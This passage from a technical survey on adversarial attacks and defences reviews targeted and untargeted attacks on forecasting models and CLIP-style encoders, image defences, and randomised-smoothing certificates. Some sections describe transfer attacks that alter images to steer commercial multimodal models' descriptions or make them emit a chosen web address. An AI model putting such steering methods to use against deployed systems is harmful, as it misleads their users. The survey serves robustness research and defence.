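Here, the model that was more robust to one attack goal was also more robust to the others. The ordinary CNN was vulnerable to all nine attacks, even the zigzag, while the LSTM withstood all nine fairly well. In one example, the attacker needed a budget 20 times as large to bring the LSTM's forecast close to the target. At that budget, the altered wind speeds had much the same shape as the false forecast, so the LSTM was responding sensibly to different weather.

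Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the CNN is more vulnerable because it has far more inputs. Each weather map contains 8,500 wind speeds, and under an $L_\infty$ budget the attacker can change all of them at once. The attack raises the wind speed in some places and lowers it in others, so the effects of positive and negative weights can add up instead of cancelling as they would under a uniform change. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in design, data and task.

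Training on untargeted attacks helped the CNN against every other goal, as expected if it made the forecasts move less under attack in general. The weakest result was for the range from 0.25 to 0.50, with a TARS of 0.46. Many clean forecasts probably lie just below this range, so a small shift covers much of the distance to it.

The untargeted attack on the adversarially trained CNN did not find the worst case. With the same budget, no attack can cause a larger error than the best untargeted one, so the performance score (PRS) should be lowest under the untargeted attack. It was 0.82 under that attack, but seven of the other eight attacks pushed it lower, down to 0.61. For a single forecast, these scores correspond to error increases of 20% and 49%. The true worst-case error must therefore be higher than 7.77%.

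The semi-targeted and targeted attacks revealed a weakness that the untargeted attack missed. The untargeted attack may have got stuck at the wrong end of the reachable set, or training may have made the CNN more resistant to that particular search than to others. The benefit of training is still large, since the ordinary CNN's PRS was at most 0.22 under any of the nine attacks.

### Encoders that resist one goal better than another

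In 2022, Petrov and Kwiatkowska found less agreement between robustness to different goals. None of the six encoders they compared, all trained without labels, was the most robust by every measure. AMDIM did best against targeted attacks. After 50 steps, 44% of the original distance to the target remained, compared with 21% to 38% for the others. But AMDIM had the highest breakaway risk, about ten times that of SimCLR, which had the lowest. After five steps of an untargeted attack, AMDIM's embeddings had also moved further, relative to the usual distances between images, than those of the other five.

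This contrast partly disappears after 50 steps, when all six encoders do equally badly against untargeted attacks. So AMDIM's embeddings can move about as far as the others', but are harder to steer towards a chosen image.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska then fine-tuned one encoder, MoCo v2, on three kinds of attack: targeted, untargeted and batch-loss. The batch-loss attack raises the encoder's training loss, which measures how well it matches two views of the same image among many other images. The table shows the results after 50 attack steps, with the relative quantile (higher is better) in the second column and the universal quantile (lower is better) in the third.

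| Fine-tuned on | Distance left, targeted attack | Relative shift, untargeted attack | Successful cat–dog impersonations | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 21% | 99.9% | 76% | 67% |
| Targeted attacks | 63% | 75% | 76% | 60% |
| Untargeted attacks | 65% | 30% | 72% | 60% |
| Batch-loss attacks | 72% | 3% | 72% | 57% |

Untargeted training worked slightly better than targeted training even against targeted attacks, and much better against untargeted ones. This fits the logic above, because a targeted training example only trains the encoder to resist movement towards one image. But the advantage against targeted attacks is only two percentage points on one encoder, so it is weak evidence by itself.

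The results in the impersonation column are less encouraging. In the shortest attack tested, fine-tuning roughly halved the success rate, from 34% to between 15% and 19%. With 50 steps, this benefit almost disappeared, although the attacked embeddings stayed much further from their targets than without fine-tuning. Petrov and Kwiatkowska note that the attacked images then had stronger, more meaningful distortions that a person could notice.

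A classifier can fail even when an attack leaves an embedding far from its target. Suppose the embeddings of a cat and a dog are 10 units apart, but differ by only 3 units in the direction that the classifier uses. If an attack removes only this difference, the remaining distance is $\sqrt{10^2 - 3^2} \approx 9.5$. The distance has fallen by only about 5%, yet the classifier gives the cat the dog's score. Reducing the average movement therefore doesn't protect the classifier if the remaining movement is enough to cross a decision boundary.

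### Two ways to fine-tune CLIP

TeCoA and FARE, two well-known methods for making CLIP more robust, differ mainly in the attack goal they train against. Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA in 2023. During training, an attacker tries to make each image match its correct caption less well, and the encoder learns to restore the match. FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't use labels. The attacker moves the embedding as far as possible, and the encoder learns to keep it near the place where the original CLIP put the clean image. With $f_0$ as the original encoder and $g(t_y)$ as the embedding of the correct caption, the two objectives are

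$$\begin{aligned}
\text{TeCoA:} \quad & \min_f \; \mathbb{E}\, \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(t_y)\big) \\
\text{FARE:} \quad & \min_f \; \mathbb{E}\, \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \big\|f(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\big\|_2^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

FARE is close to stability regularisation for embeddings, and in theory its protection should carry over to other goals better than TeCoA's. A common version of CLIP has embeddings with 512 coordinates, and researchers often fine-tune it on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The differences between 200 caption embeddings span at most 199 dimensions. An image embedding can therefore move in at least 313 other dimensions without changing which label ranks first, so TeCoA's training puts little pressure on the model to limit that movement. The same movement might change the result of a different downstream task.

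Three papers compare the methods under label-based attacks, averaging over many datasets:

| Test | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, attacked | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues, budget 1/255 | 43.1% | 26.0% | 58.7% | 17.9% |
| Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, budget 4/255 | 35.6% | 8.5% | 46.5% | 4.1% |
| Nie and colleagues, budget 1/255 | 43.6% | 42.3% | 50.1% | 48.9% |

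In the first two tests, TeCoA is more robust to the label-based goal it was trained for, while FARE stays more accurate on clean images. FARE's theoretical advantage depends on how much training reduces movement, and too much movement evidently remains with the larger budget.

Unlike the first two tests, the third found almost no loss under attack for either method. One reason may be that Nie and colleagues used versions fine-tuned on the full ImageNet, whereas the other two papers used Tiny-ImageNet. But TeCoA's results on photos of aircraft suggest a problem with the attack, because its accuracy was higher under attack (7.9%) than on clean images (5.2%). An attack optimised against TeCoA should not make it more accurate, so Nie and colleagues probably created the altered images with the original CLIP. In that case, the test mostly shows that attacks on one encoder often fail on another.

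Only one of these comparisons covers several goals, and the same doubt applies to it. Nie and colleagues report that FARE labels 48.0% of clean ImageNet photos correctly, and 46% to 47% under attack, whether the attacker pushes the embedding away from the correct caption, towards a wrong label or away from the clean embedding. But the attacks weren't made for FARE, so this isn't strong evidence that limiting how far the embedding moves protects against every goal. The comparison doesn't include TeCoA.

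Even the wording of a label-based goal affects robustness. Zhang, Huang and colleagues replaced the single caption in TGA-ZSR, an existing fine-tuning method, with several descriptions of each class. Average accuracy under attack rose from 31.5% to 35.4%, and on three datasets the new version did better with each of 13 caption wordings. Against AutoAttack, a stronger standard attack, average accuracy rose only from 28.9% to 30.1%.

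### Repairing images instead of retraining the model

Fine-tuning makes CLIP much less accurate, so many newer defences try to repair attacked images when the model receives them. TTC (2025) alters the image again to push its embedding away from its current position. ET3 (2026) alters the image to lower its "energy", a measure of how unusual the image is for the model.

Nie and colleagues' own method, CSR, compares the embedding of an image with that of a blurred copy. Attacks on CLIP rely mostly on fine detail, so blurring changes the embedding of an attacked image much more than that of a clean one. If the two embeddings differ too much, CSR alters the image to move its embedding closer to the blurred copy's and further from the original embedding. *Backdoor as Probe* describes BaP, which edits one layer of CLIP so that the shifts typical of attacks produce a strong internal signal. BaP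 then repairs only the images that trigger this signal.

The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photos that CLIP labels correctly with each defence. The attacks use 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255. The figures for ET3 and BaP come from *Backdoor as Probe* and the others from Nie and colleagues.

| Defence | Clean | Away from correct caption | Towards a wrong label | Away from clean embedding |
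|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| TTC | 40.9 | 2.7 | 25.4 | 10.2 |
| ET3 | 58.6 | 3.3 | 24.5 | 15.9 |
| CSR | 62.5 | 60.3 | 46.9 | 49.7 |
| BaP | 60.3 | 34.6 | 36.1 | 42.4 |

No goal is the hardest for every defence. CSR does best when the attacker pushes away from the correct caption, which is where the other three do worst. TTC would look moderately useful if tested only on targeted attacks, but barely effective if tested only on attacks that push away from the correct caption. CSR looks better than BaP throughout, but *Backdoor as Probe* generated its attacks against the edited model, which may have made them harder to repair.

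Su and Balogh offer an explanation for CSR's pattern, based on a similar result with their own defence, ATAC. ATAC creates five flipped or rotated versions of an image and records how the embedding shifts for each. These shifts point in scattered directions for clean images but in roughly the same direction for attacked ones. If the directions are similar enough, ATAC corrects the embedding along their average.

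Across six datasets, ATAC kept 81% accuracy when the attacker maximised the loss for the correct label, but 35% against a targeted attack and 38% against a label-free attack. Su and Balogh argue that pushing an embedding directly away from the correct label also reveals where that label lies, and that ATAC uses this information to reverse the shift. Accuracy rose to 89% when they let the attacker change each pixel by half the brightness range, and fell to 54% when the attacker stopped as soon as the predicted label changed.

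On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photos in 100 classes, ATAC labelled 86% of attacked images correctly but only 53% of clean ones. A defence can't extract more information from an image than it contains, so the extra information must have come from the attack. CSR also does slightly better on attacked images than on clean ones in some tests, and Nie and colleagues give a similar explanation. We can infer little from results like these about robustness to other attack goals.

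An attacker who knows about the defence can also include it in the objective. Su and Balogh did this for ATAC by optimising the perturbation through the whole process, including the correction. On six datasets, some of which differ from the earlier ones, ATAC's accuracy fell from 67–91% to 3–16%. A comparable attack reduced TTC's accuracy to at most 5%.

*Backdoor as Probe* tests an attack that also suppresses BaP's warning signal. With a budget of 1/255, this attack lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 39.6% to 27.2%. It doesn't account for the repair step, so one that does might lower accuracy further. Nie and colleagues' three attack objectives likewise include only CLIP's embeddings, not CSR's repair. The table therefore shows how the defences handle different goals when the attacker ignores the defence.

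Robustness across attack goals also doesn't guarantee robustness to other kinds of perturbation. CSR kept 57.3% accuracy when the attacker placed a small patch in a corner of the image, but only 3.7% when the attacker changed the colours of the whole image. Blurring removes fine detail but not a change in colour, so the blurred copy of the image was misleading too.

### When is the loss on clean inputs worth it?

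A defence that makes a model worse on ordinary inputs pays off only if attacks are common enough. If it costs $c$ percentage points on clean inputs and gains $g$ points on attacked ones, it improves the average once the share of attacked inputs exceeds

$$\frac{c}{c + g}.$$

The table applies this to some of the results above, using errors for the wind models and accuracy for CLIP. The two ATAC rows use the same six datasets.

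| Defence | Loss on clean inputs | Gain on attacked inputs | Share of attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, wind CNN | 0.98 | 38.41 | 2.5% |
| Adversarial training, wind LSTM | 0.34 | 0.31 | 52% |
| FARE, tested by Su and Balogh | 16.1 | 4.0 | 80% |
| FARE, tested by Nie and colleagues | 13.5 | 47.9 | 22% |
| ATAC, ordinary attack | 2.9 | 79.6 | 3.5% |
| ATAC, attack adapted to the defence | 2.9 | 7.7 | 28% |

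For the LSTM, adversarial training makes sense only if an attacker tampers with more than half of all forecasts. For the CNN, tampering with one forecast in 40 is enough to justify it, and the hidden weakness of its untargeted test would hardly change that. This calculation gives every percentage point of error the same weight, so an operator who fears rare but disastrous errors has reason to accept a larger increase in error on untampered forecasts than it suggests.

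## Does reaching a target embedding mean that other models see the target?

An attacker who aims for a target embedding often reports success as a similarity score. For example, an altered photo of a cat might have a cosine similarity of 0.48 to the words "a photo of a dog". But this score comes from the same encoder the attacker optimised against. A high score therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but not that other models would detect a dog in the image.

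Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, measured how much the score reveals about other models. They distinguish five levels of evidence that an attack has put a target into an image:

- **Level 0, intent.** The attacker has chosen a target. The image may not have changed at all.
- **Level 1, alignment.** The attacked encoder computes a high similarity to the target.
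- **Level 2, independent recovery.** A model that played no part in the attack recognises the target.
- **Level 3, downstream effect.** A caption, an answer or a search result changes towards the target.
- **Level 4, human recognition.** People see the target.

Evidence at one level doesn't establish the next. Yang and Zhou's experiments compare levels 1 and 2.

### An independent judge and its controls

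Their judge is ResNet-50, an image classifier that learned from labelled ImageNet photos. Its design and training both differ from those of the attacked encoders, so it is less likely to share their weaknesses. It computes a score $z_c$ for each of 1,000 classes. For a target class $a$, Yang and Zhou use the margin

$$m_a(x) = z_a(x) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{999}\sum_{c \ne a} e^{z_c(x)}\Big),$$

which compares the target's score with those of all other classes, giving most weight to the highest.

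A rising margin isn't enough to show that the target appeared. If an attack merely ruins a photo of a cat, the cat score drops and the margins of all other classes rise, including the dog's. Yang and Zhou therefore subtract the average rise for 16 randomly chosen classes $a'$:

$$S_a = \big[m_a(x') - m_a(x)\big] - \operatorname*{mean}_{a'}\big[m_{a'}(x') - m_{a'}(x)\big].$$

These shuffled targets are the negative control. $S_a$ is about zero if the attack increased the match with the dog no more than the match with a teapot or a bus.

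As a positive control, Yang and Zhou blended the original images with real photos of the target class. This confirmed that the judge responds to the target when it is present, and that $S_a$ increases with the target's share of the blend. A 50% blend, which resembles a double exposure, scored 5.37 on average. They set this score as the reference level before running the main attack experiments.

Classifier scores are logarithms of relative probabilities, so a value of 5.37 means the target became about $e^{5.37} \approx 215$ times as likely relative to a typical other class. With 1,000 classes, the target is often still far from first place. Even with the 50% blend, the target was among the judge's top five classes only 32 percentage points more often than with the unaltered image.

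### Six encoders under the same attack

The attack raises an image's similarity to the target class's caption and lowers its similarity to the true class's caption. Yang and Zhou ran it on standard CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model with a different training objective) and four adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP (TeCoA, FARE, PMG and TRADES). Each result below is an average over 300 image-target pairs, with a budget of 64/255.

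| Attacked encoder | Similarity to target caption | Independent evidence $S_a$ | Target in judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1% |
| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.66 | 2% |
| FARE | 0.38 | 3.29 | 18% |
| TRADES | 0.32 | 4.30 | 21% |
| PMG | 0.32 | 4.90 | 26% |
| TeCoA | 0.32 | 4.98 | 27% |

In a separate experiment with only CLIP, FARE and TeCoA, the target entered the top five for 29% of the images attacked on TeCoA and 1% of those attacked on CLIP. With a vision transformer as a second judge, the encoders ranked in the same order at the two larger budgets.

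No encoder reached the reference level of 5.37 on average. TeCoA came close in both experiments (5.24 and 4.98), as did PMG (4.90). When Yang and Zhou measured the 50% blend again on other images, it scored only 4.65, below all three of these results, so they leave these cases undecided. The reference level is a convention in any case. The attack on TeCoA did almost as much as the blend by the top-five measure.

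These near misses required letting the attacker change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which people would usually notice. With a budget of 16/255, the evidence was about 3 or less for every encoder. At 4/255, it was below 0.4, although the similarity on CLIP had already reached 0.43. The same budget cut CLIP's accuracy to about zero in the tests described earlier, so an attack strong enough to do that can still give another model almost no evidence of the target.

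### When a higher similarity means more evidence

Yang and Zhou also checked, within each of the three encoders in the smaller experiment, whether the images that gained the most similarity showed the most independent evidence of the target. For TeCoA and FARE, images that gained more similarity tended to show more evidence, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. For standard CLIP, the correlation was practically zero at every budget.

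Even on robust encoders, the correlations leave most of the variation unexplained. Yang and Zhou later tried to predict which images would put the target in the judge's top five. A prediction based only on the encoder and the budget ranked a successful image above an unsuccessful one 82.9% of the time. Adding the gain in similarity raised this to 83.9%.

Comparing similarities between encoders is even less reliable. In the three-encoder experiment, the ranking by similarity was the exact reverse of the ranking by evidence, with CLIP having the highest similarity and the least evidence. Yang and Zhou predicted that this reversal would also hold for six encoders, but SigLIP had both the lowest similarity and the least evidence, and the correlation vanished.

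Optimising harder usually didn't increase the evidence. Yang and Zhou compared their 20-step attack with two stronger ones on three encoders at two budgets. Their attack produced the most evidence in five of the six combinations, and PGD did slightly better in the other. On CLIP with the largest budget, 100 steps of PGD raised the similarity from 0.49 to 0.63, but the evidence fell from 0.75 to 0.61.

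The study covers one dataset, ImageNet-100, and one attack objective, with no human test and no downstream task. The encoders differ in more than robustness, so the comparison can't prove that adversarial training caused the difference. A high score from the judge also doesn't prove that the target is visible, since classifiers like ResNet-50 are themselves vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### Why robust encoders might transfer more

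A simple linear model reproduces much of this pattern. Suppose the similarity to the target has the gradient $s + u$ on the attacked encoder. The judge's target score also responds to $s$, while $u$ is peculiar to the encoder, perpendicular to $s$, and has no effect on the judge. With a Euclidean budget $\epsilon$, the best attack moves the image along $s + u$. The two scores then rise by

$$\text{encoder: } \epsilon\sqrt{\|s\|^2 + \|u\|^2}, \qquad \text{judge: } \frac{\epsilon\,\|s\|^2}{\sqrt{\|s\|^2 + \|u\|^2}} .$$

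Let $\|s\| = 1$. If an ordinary encoder has $\|u\| = 10$, the attack raises its similarity by about $10\epsilon$ and the judge's score by $0.10\epsilon$. If adversarial training shrinks $\|u\|$ to 1, the similarity rises by only $1.4\epsilon$, about a seventh as much, but the judge's score rises by $0.71\epsilon$, about seven times as much. Yang and Zhou find their results consistent with explanations of this kind but did not test the mechanism.

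Research on image classifiers gives partial support. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), adversarial examples made on adversarially trained classifiers consistently reduced other models' accuracy more than those made on ordinary classifiers. However, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no consistent relation between a classifier's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred. It sorted 68 defended classifiers into ten groups by robustness and tested one from each.

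Both results can be right, because the second paper compares defended models only with each other. Some robustness may help an attack transfer even if more robustness doesn't help further. Ten models are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Both papers count wrong answers, which is weaker evidence than checking whether a chosen target appears.

### When the same encoder makes the decision

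An attacker doesn't always need other models to recognise the target, because a search engine, image generator or chatbot that uses the attacked encoder receives the embedding the attacker chose.

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) attacked ImageBind, an encoder that maps images, sounds and text into one space. They altered images so that their embeddings matched the text embedding of an unrelated label. Unaltered images had an average similarity of 0.29 to their own labels. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the altered images reached 0.96 with the unrelated labels, and ImageBind assigned those labels every time.

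They then gave the altered images to an ordinary image classifier. They also had an image generator produce new pictures from the embeddings, and classified those too:

| Picture given to the classifier | Original label | Target label |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 85% | 0% |
| Altered image | 77% | 0% |
| Generated from the original's embedding | 42% | 0% |
| Generated from the altered image's embedding | 0% | 64% |

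The classifier never identified the target in the altered image and usually still gave the original label. But the generator drew the target in 64% of cases, and in 92% the target was among the classifier's top five labels for the generated image. The generator reproduced the attacker's targets more reliably than the content of the original images, probably because the altered images matched their targets much more closely than real images match their labels.

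How close a match has to be depends on the task, even when the encoder is the same. Zhang and colleagues also attacked ImageBind without using its gradients, by sending it images and observing the similarities. When they stopped at an average similarity of 0.26, ImageBind gave 98% of the images the target label, but the generator drew the target for none of them. After more queries, the similarity reached 0.37 and the generator drew the target for 38% of the images. They therefore object to papers that report only similarity without testing the downstream task.

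The attacked image doesn't have to show anything. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) starts from a blank white image, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time, and keeps the change if it raises the similarity to the target. After 50,000 attempts, the image is still blank except for a few hundred coloured dots. The paper then ranks 1,000 possible targets by their similarity to this image.

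| Encoder and targets | Colour values changed | Chosen target ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, captions of ImageNet classes | 0.29% | 94% |
| OpenCLIP, captions of Flickr photos | 0.28% | 88% |
| DINOv3, average embeddings of ImageNet classes | 0.61% | 86% |

OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and DINOv3 is an encoder trained on images alone. For the ImageNet captions, the dotted images had an average similarity of 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photos of the class. With the same number of random dots, the target ranked first 0.1% of the time, which is chance for 1,000 targets, so the result depends on which dots are used and not just on how many.

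These dots rarely work on other encoders. When an image was made for one encoder, another encoder ranked the target first in only 0.2% to 1.1% of cases, even when the two were versions of OpenCLIP that differ in how finely they divide an image. Gupta and colleagues argue that this hardly matters for a system with a fixed encoder, since the attacker only has to fool that one.

However, the system also has to process the image exactly as the attacker expects. In tests with 64 targets per setting, saving the images as JPEGs of ordinary quality reduced the success rate from 94% to 14% on ImageNet captions and from 83% to zero on DINOv3. Many websites compress or resize uploads automatically.

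JPEG compression also reduced the success of Zhang and colleagues' ordinary attacks on ImageBind from 100% to 5%. But when they included an approximation of the compression in the optimisation, success after compression rose to 88%. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, defend ImageBind by having a generative model reconstruct the input several times and combining the results, which cuts the attack's success to nearly zero. An attacker who included the reconstructions in the optimisation might again succeed more often.

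### Matching several encoders at once

An attacker who doesn't know the deployed encoder can match the target on several others and hope that the attack transfers to it. In the linear model above, attacking three ordinary encoders together raises the judge's score by $0.17\epsilon$ instead of $0.10\epsilon$, because the parts specific to each encoder partly cancel while the part they share does not.

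To transfer to other models, an attack has to change the image's pixels, because different encoders don't share embedding coordinates. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that changes to input images transfer between image classifiers, but changes made directly to a network's internal representations hardly transfer.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, attacks on one encoder transferred only to closely related encoders. ImageBind builds on a transformer version of CLIP, while AudioCLIP, an encoder for images, sounds and text, builds on a convolutional version.

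| Attacked encoder | Success on ImageBind | Success on AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer OpenCLIP | 100% | 1% |
| Convolutional OpenCLIP | 0% | 88% |
| Both together | 100% | 90% |

An image that matched the target in both encoders worked on both families of models, but this doesn't show that it would work on an unrelated model. The AudioCLIP results come from a partially trained version that was still close to CLIP, and the attacks did not transfer to the fully trained version. Only 3% of the attacks transferred directly to Titan, a commercial encoder from Amazon. Using them as a starting point for further queries to Titan raised the success rate to 42%.

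Newer attacks transfer much better. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered images to match the embeddings of target images and their captions in three CLIP encoders, then tested the altered images on ten commercial models that describe images. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the descriptions resembled those of the target image in 77% of cases on average, compared with 0.6% to 66% for six earlier methods.

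Several differences may explain why Yang and Zhou found almost no such effect after attacking standard CLIP with the same budget. Their attack matched a caption on a single encoder, and their stronger attacks only optimised that match harder. The newer attack optimises for a match that holds on several encoders, in several of their layers, and for different crops of the image. Its perturbations also contain recognisable contours of the target, so other models may be responding to real visual evidence. Commercial models may also have vision encoders that resemble CLIP more than ResNet-50 does.

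Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that matching one embedding also transfers poorly because a single vector summarises the whole image and discards much of the detail in its parts. Two images can have the same embedding on one encoder and still differ in details that another encoder uses. Their attack therefore also matches groups of image patches, and it outperformed earlier transfer attacks.

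### A changed answer and a chosen answer

An attacked image can change a model's description without making it related to the target. Liu and Lao (2026) scored these two effects separately in *VisInject*. They combined two existing attacks to try to make four open models mention a chosen phrase, such as a web address, and compared 6,615 pairs of answers to clean and altered images. The answers changed in 66% of pairs, but anything related to the target appeared in only 0.8%, and the phrase itself appeared in two pairs.

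If every changed answer counted as a success, the attack's success rate would be 66%, even though it almost never delivered its message. These targets are harder than those in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, because a web address must be correct in every character, while many descriptions of a market scene are acceptable.

For the 77% in that study, an attack succeeded if a language model rated the similarity of two descriptions above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) reproduces instructions for this kind of rating, in which 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. A success therefore means that the model described roughly the right subject. Unrelated descriptions rarely pass, since the weakest of the earlier attacks succeeded in only 0.6% of cases.

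The choice of judge still affects the comparison between attacks. *Beyond Random Starts* used two language models to rate the same descriptions. Its new method improved the average rating equally under both, but the success rate rose less under the more lenient judge, which had already counted most of the old method's results as successes. The success rate depends on a tolerance, here a rating threshold of 0.5, so success rates from different judges aren't directly comparable.

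### Which evidence supports which claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The attack reached its target embedding | Similarity on the attacked encoder |
| A search engine with this encoder will return the image | The image's rank among competing items, after the engine's own resizing and compression |
| A generator with this encoder will produce the target | A check of the generated output |
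| An unrelated model recognises the target | An independent judge, with real targets and shuffled targets as controls |
| Commercial models will describe the target | Their descriptions, compared with the target as well as with the original |
| People see the target | An experiment with people |

A similarity score or a classifier can't replace human participants in testing whether people see the target. Yang and Zhou cite earlier experiments in which small perturbations biased people's judgements towards the attacker's chosen class. Some attacks may therefore affect people too, but the dotted images show that an image can get an almost perfect retrieval score even when people can't see the target in it.

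## What can be guaranteed about a continuous output under attack?

An experiment can only show that the attacks somebody tried have failed. A certificate covers every perturbation up to a certain size, including those that nobody has thought of. For a model $g$, an input $x$ and a tolerance $\tau$, it states a radius $R$ such that

$$|g(x+\delta) - g(x)| \le \tau \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_2 \le R .$$

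Such a limit restricts all three attack goals, again by the triangle inequality. The output stays at least $D - \tau$ away from a target at distance $D$ from the clean output, it can't enter a range more than $\tau$ away from the clean output, and its error grows by at most $\tau$. The defender therefore doesn't have to guess what the attacker wants. However, finding $R$ is hard for a large neural network.

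### How random noise leads to a proof

The methods below all use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and combines the results. For regression it works like this:

1. Make $n$ copies of the input and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Combine the $n$ outputs into one prediction, for example their mean or median. This is the output of the "smoothed" model.
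4. Use the spread of the outputs to calculate $R$.

An attacker who alters the input only shifts the centre of the noise. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the noisy copies of the clean input and those of the altered input come from nearly the same distribution, so the model's outputs are distributed similarly too. To be exact, if a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$ produce a certain result, then the share for $x + \delta$ is at least

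$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$. For example, if 90% of the copies produce the result and the perturbation is half as large as $\sigma$, at least 78% still do so after the attack. The formula holds for any model, because it makes no use of the model's inner workings.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight guarantee of this kind for classifiers. The smoothed classifier outputs the label that gets the most votes among the noisy copies. On ImageNet, it was correct and provably stable for 49% of images against perturbations with an $L_2$ norm below 0.5. Real-valued outputs can't be counted as votes, so methods for regression need another way to combine them.

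### Mean or median?

Taking the mean is the obvious choice, but the resulting guarantee can be very loose. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, give the bound for a model whose outputs always lie between $l$ and $u$. If the smoothed output is $g(x)$, an attack with budget $\epsilon$ can move it no further than

$$l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{g(x)-l}{u-l}\Big) \pm \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

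Suppose a model's wind forecasts, on a scale from 0 to 1, average 0.40 over noisy copies of the input, and the attack budget is half the noise level. The bound guarantees only that the average under attack stays between 0.23 and 0.60. This range would be the same even if every noisy copy gave exactly 0.40, because the formula uses only the mean and the limits of the scale. The bound gives no guarantee for outputs without such limits.

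Chiang and colleagues use the median instead. Under attack, the median stays between two percentiles of the clean input's noisy outputs:

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

With the same budget, the attacked median lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the noisy forecasts. If those forecasts follow a normal distribution with mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.02, the bounds are 0.39 and 0.41. A few extreme outputs don't affect these bounds, and the output scale doesn't need a minimum or maximum.

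Percentiles also give a separate limit for each direction, which a single tolerance would not show. If the forecast is 0.40, the 31st percentile is 0.39 and the 69th is 0.46, an attacker can lower the forecast by at most 0.01 but might raise it by as much as 0.06.

In practice the method estimates the percentiles from a finite sample, so it widens the limits slightly to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 noisy outputs, the upper limit at 99% confidence is roughly the 726th smallest output instead of the 692nd.

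Chiang and colleagues built median smoothing for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image. They certify the four coordinates of a box separately, then check all 16 combinations of the coordinates' upper and lower limits to find the box that overlaps least with the correct one. Another advantage of the median over the mean is that each coordinate is always a value the detector produced. If the detector puts the box around a dog in half the noisy copies of the image and around a car in the other half, the mean is a box around the space between them.

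### Certifying an accepted range

The next two methods start from the user's tolerance. The user defines an accepted range around the model's output, such as half a metre either way for a camera's position, and the method measures the share $p_A$ of noisy outputs inside it. Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, call a model robust if its output stays in the range with at least a probability $P$ that the user chooses. For a single noisy output, this holds up to a radius of

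$$R = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(P)\big).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $P = 0.9$, the radius is 0.52. Unlike the certificate at the start of this section, this one allows the output to leave the range up to one time in ten.

Averaging many noisy outputs should make the prediction steadier, but a single extreme output can move the average outside the accepted range. *RS-Reg* therefore assumes that the outputs have known limits. Its guarantee for finite samples also needs a "discount", meaning the user accepts a wider range for the average than for single outputs.

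Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (2024), remove both conditions with a trimmed mean. They sort the $n$ noisy outputs, discard a fraction $\alpha$ from each end and average the rest. The trimmed mean equals the ordinary mean when $\alpha = 0$ and becomes the median as $\alpha$ approaches one half.

The proof is short. If at most $\alpha n$ outputs are outside the accepted range, trimming removes all of them, whichever end they are at. The remaining outputs are all inside the range, so their average is too. The probability of success is therefore at least the probability that no more than $\alpha n$ of the $n$ outputs fall outside, which follows from the binomial distribution. Suppose each of 50 outputs has a 90% chance of being inside:

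| Share trimmed at each end | Guaranteed probability that the result is in the range |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.15 | 94% |
| 0.20 | 99% |

The first row is very low because the proof must allow for outputs of any size, so without trimming, all 50 outputs must be inside. With heavy trimming and many samples, only slightly more than half of the outputs need to be inside, and the radius approaches $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the example above, the radius would rise from 0.52 to almost 1.16.

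Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues tested α-smoothing on a system that estimates a camera's position from its photo. They accepted errors of up to 5 metres for a courtyard and a church, and up to 1 metre for a college. Trimming consistently reduced the certified median error, a score that adds a penalty of 1.5 metres for every photo whose certificate is too small. Photos with poor light or blocked views often got no certificate. The estimates of $p_A$ came from 100 samples per photo and used a confidence level of only 75%, so the results are less solid than the word "certified" suggests.

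### A certificate centred on the prediction

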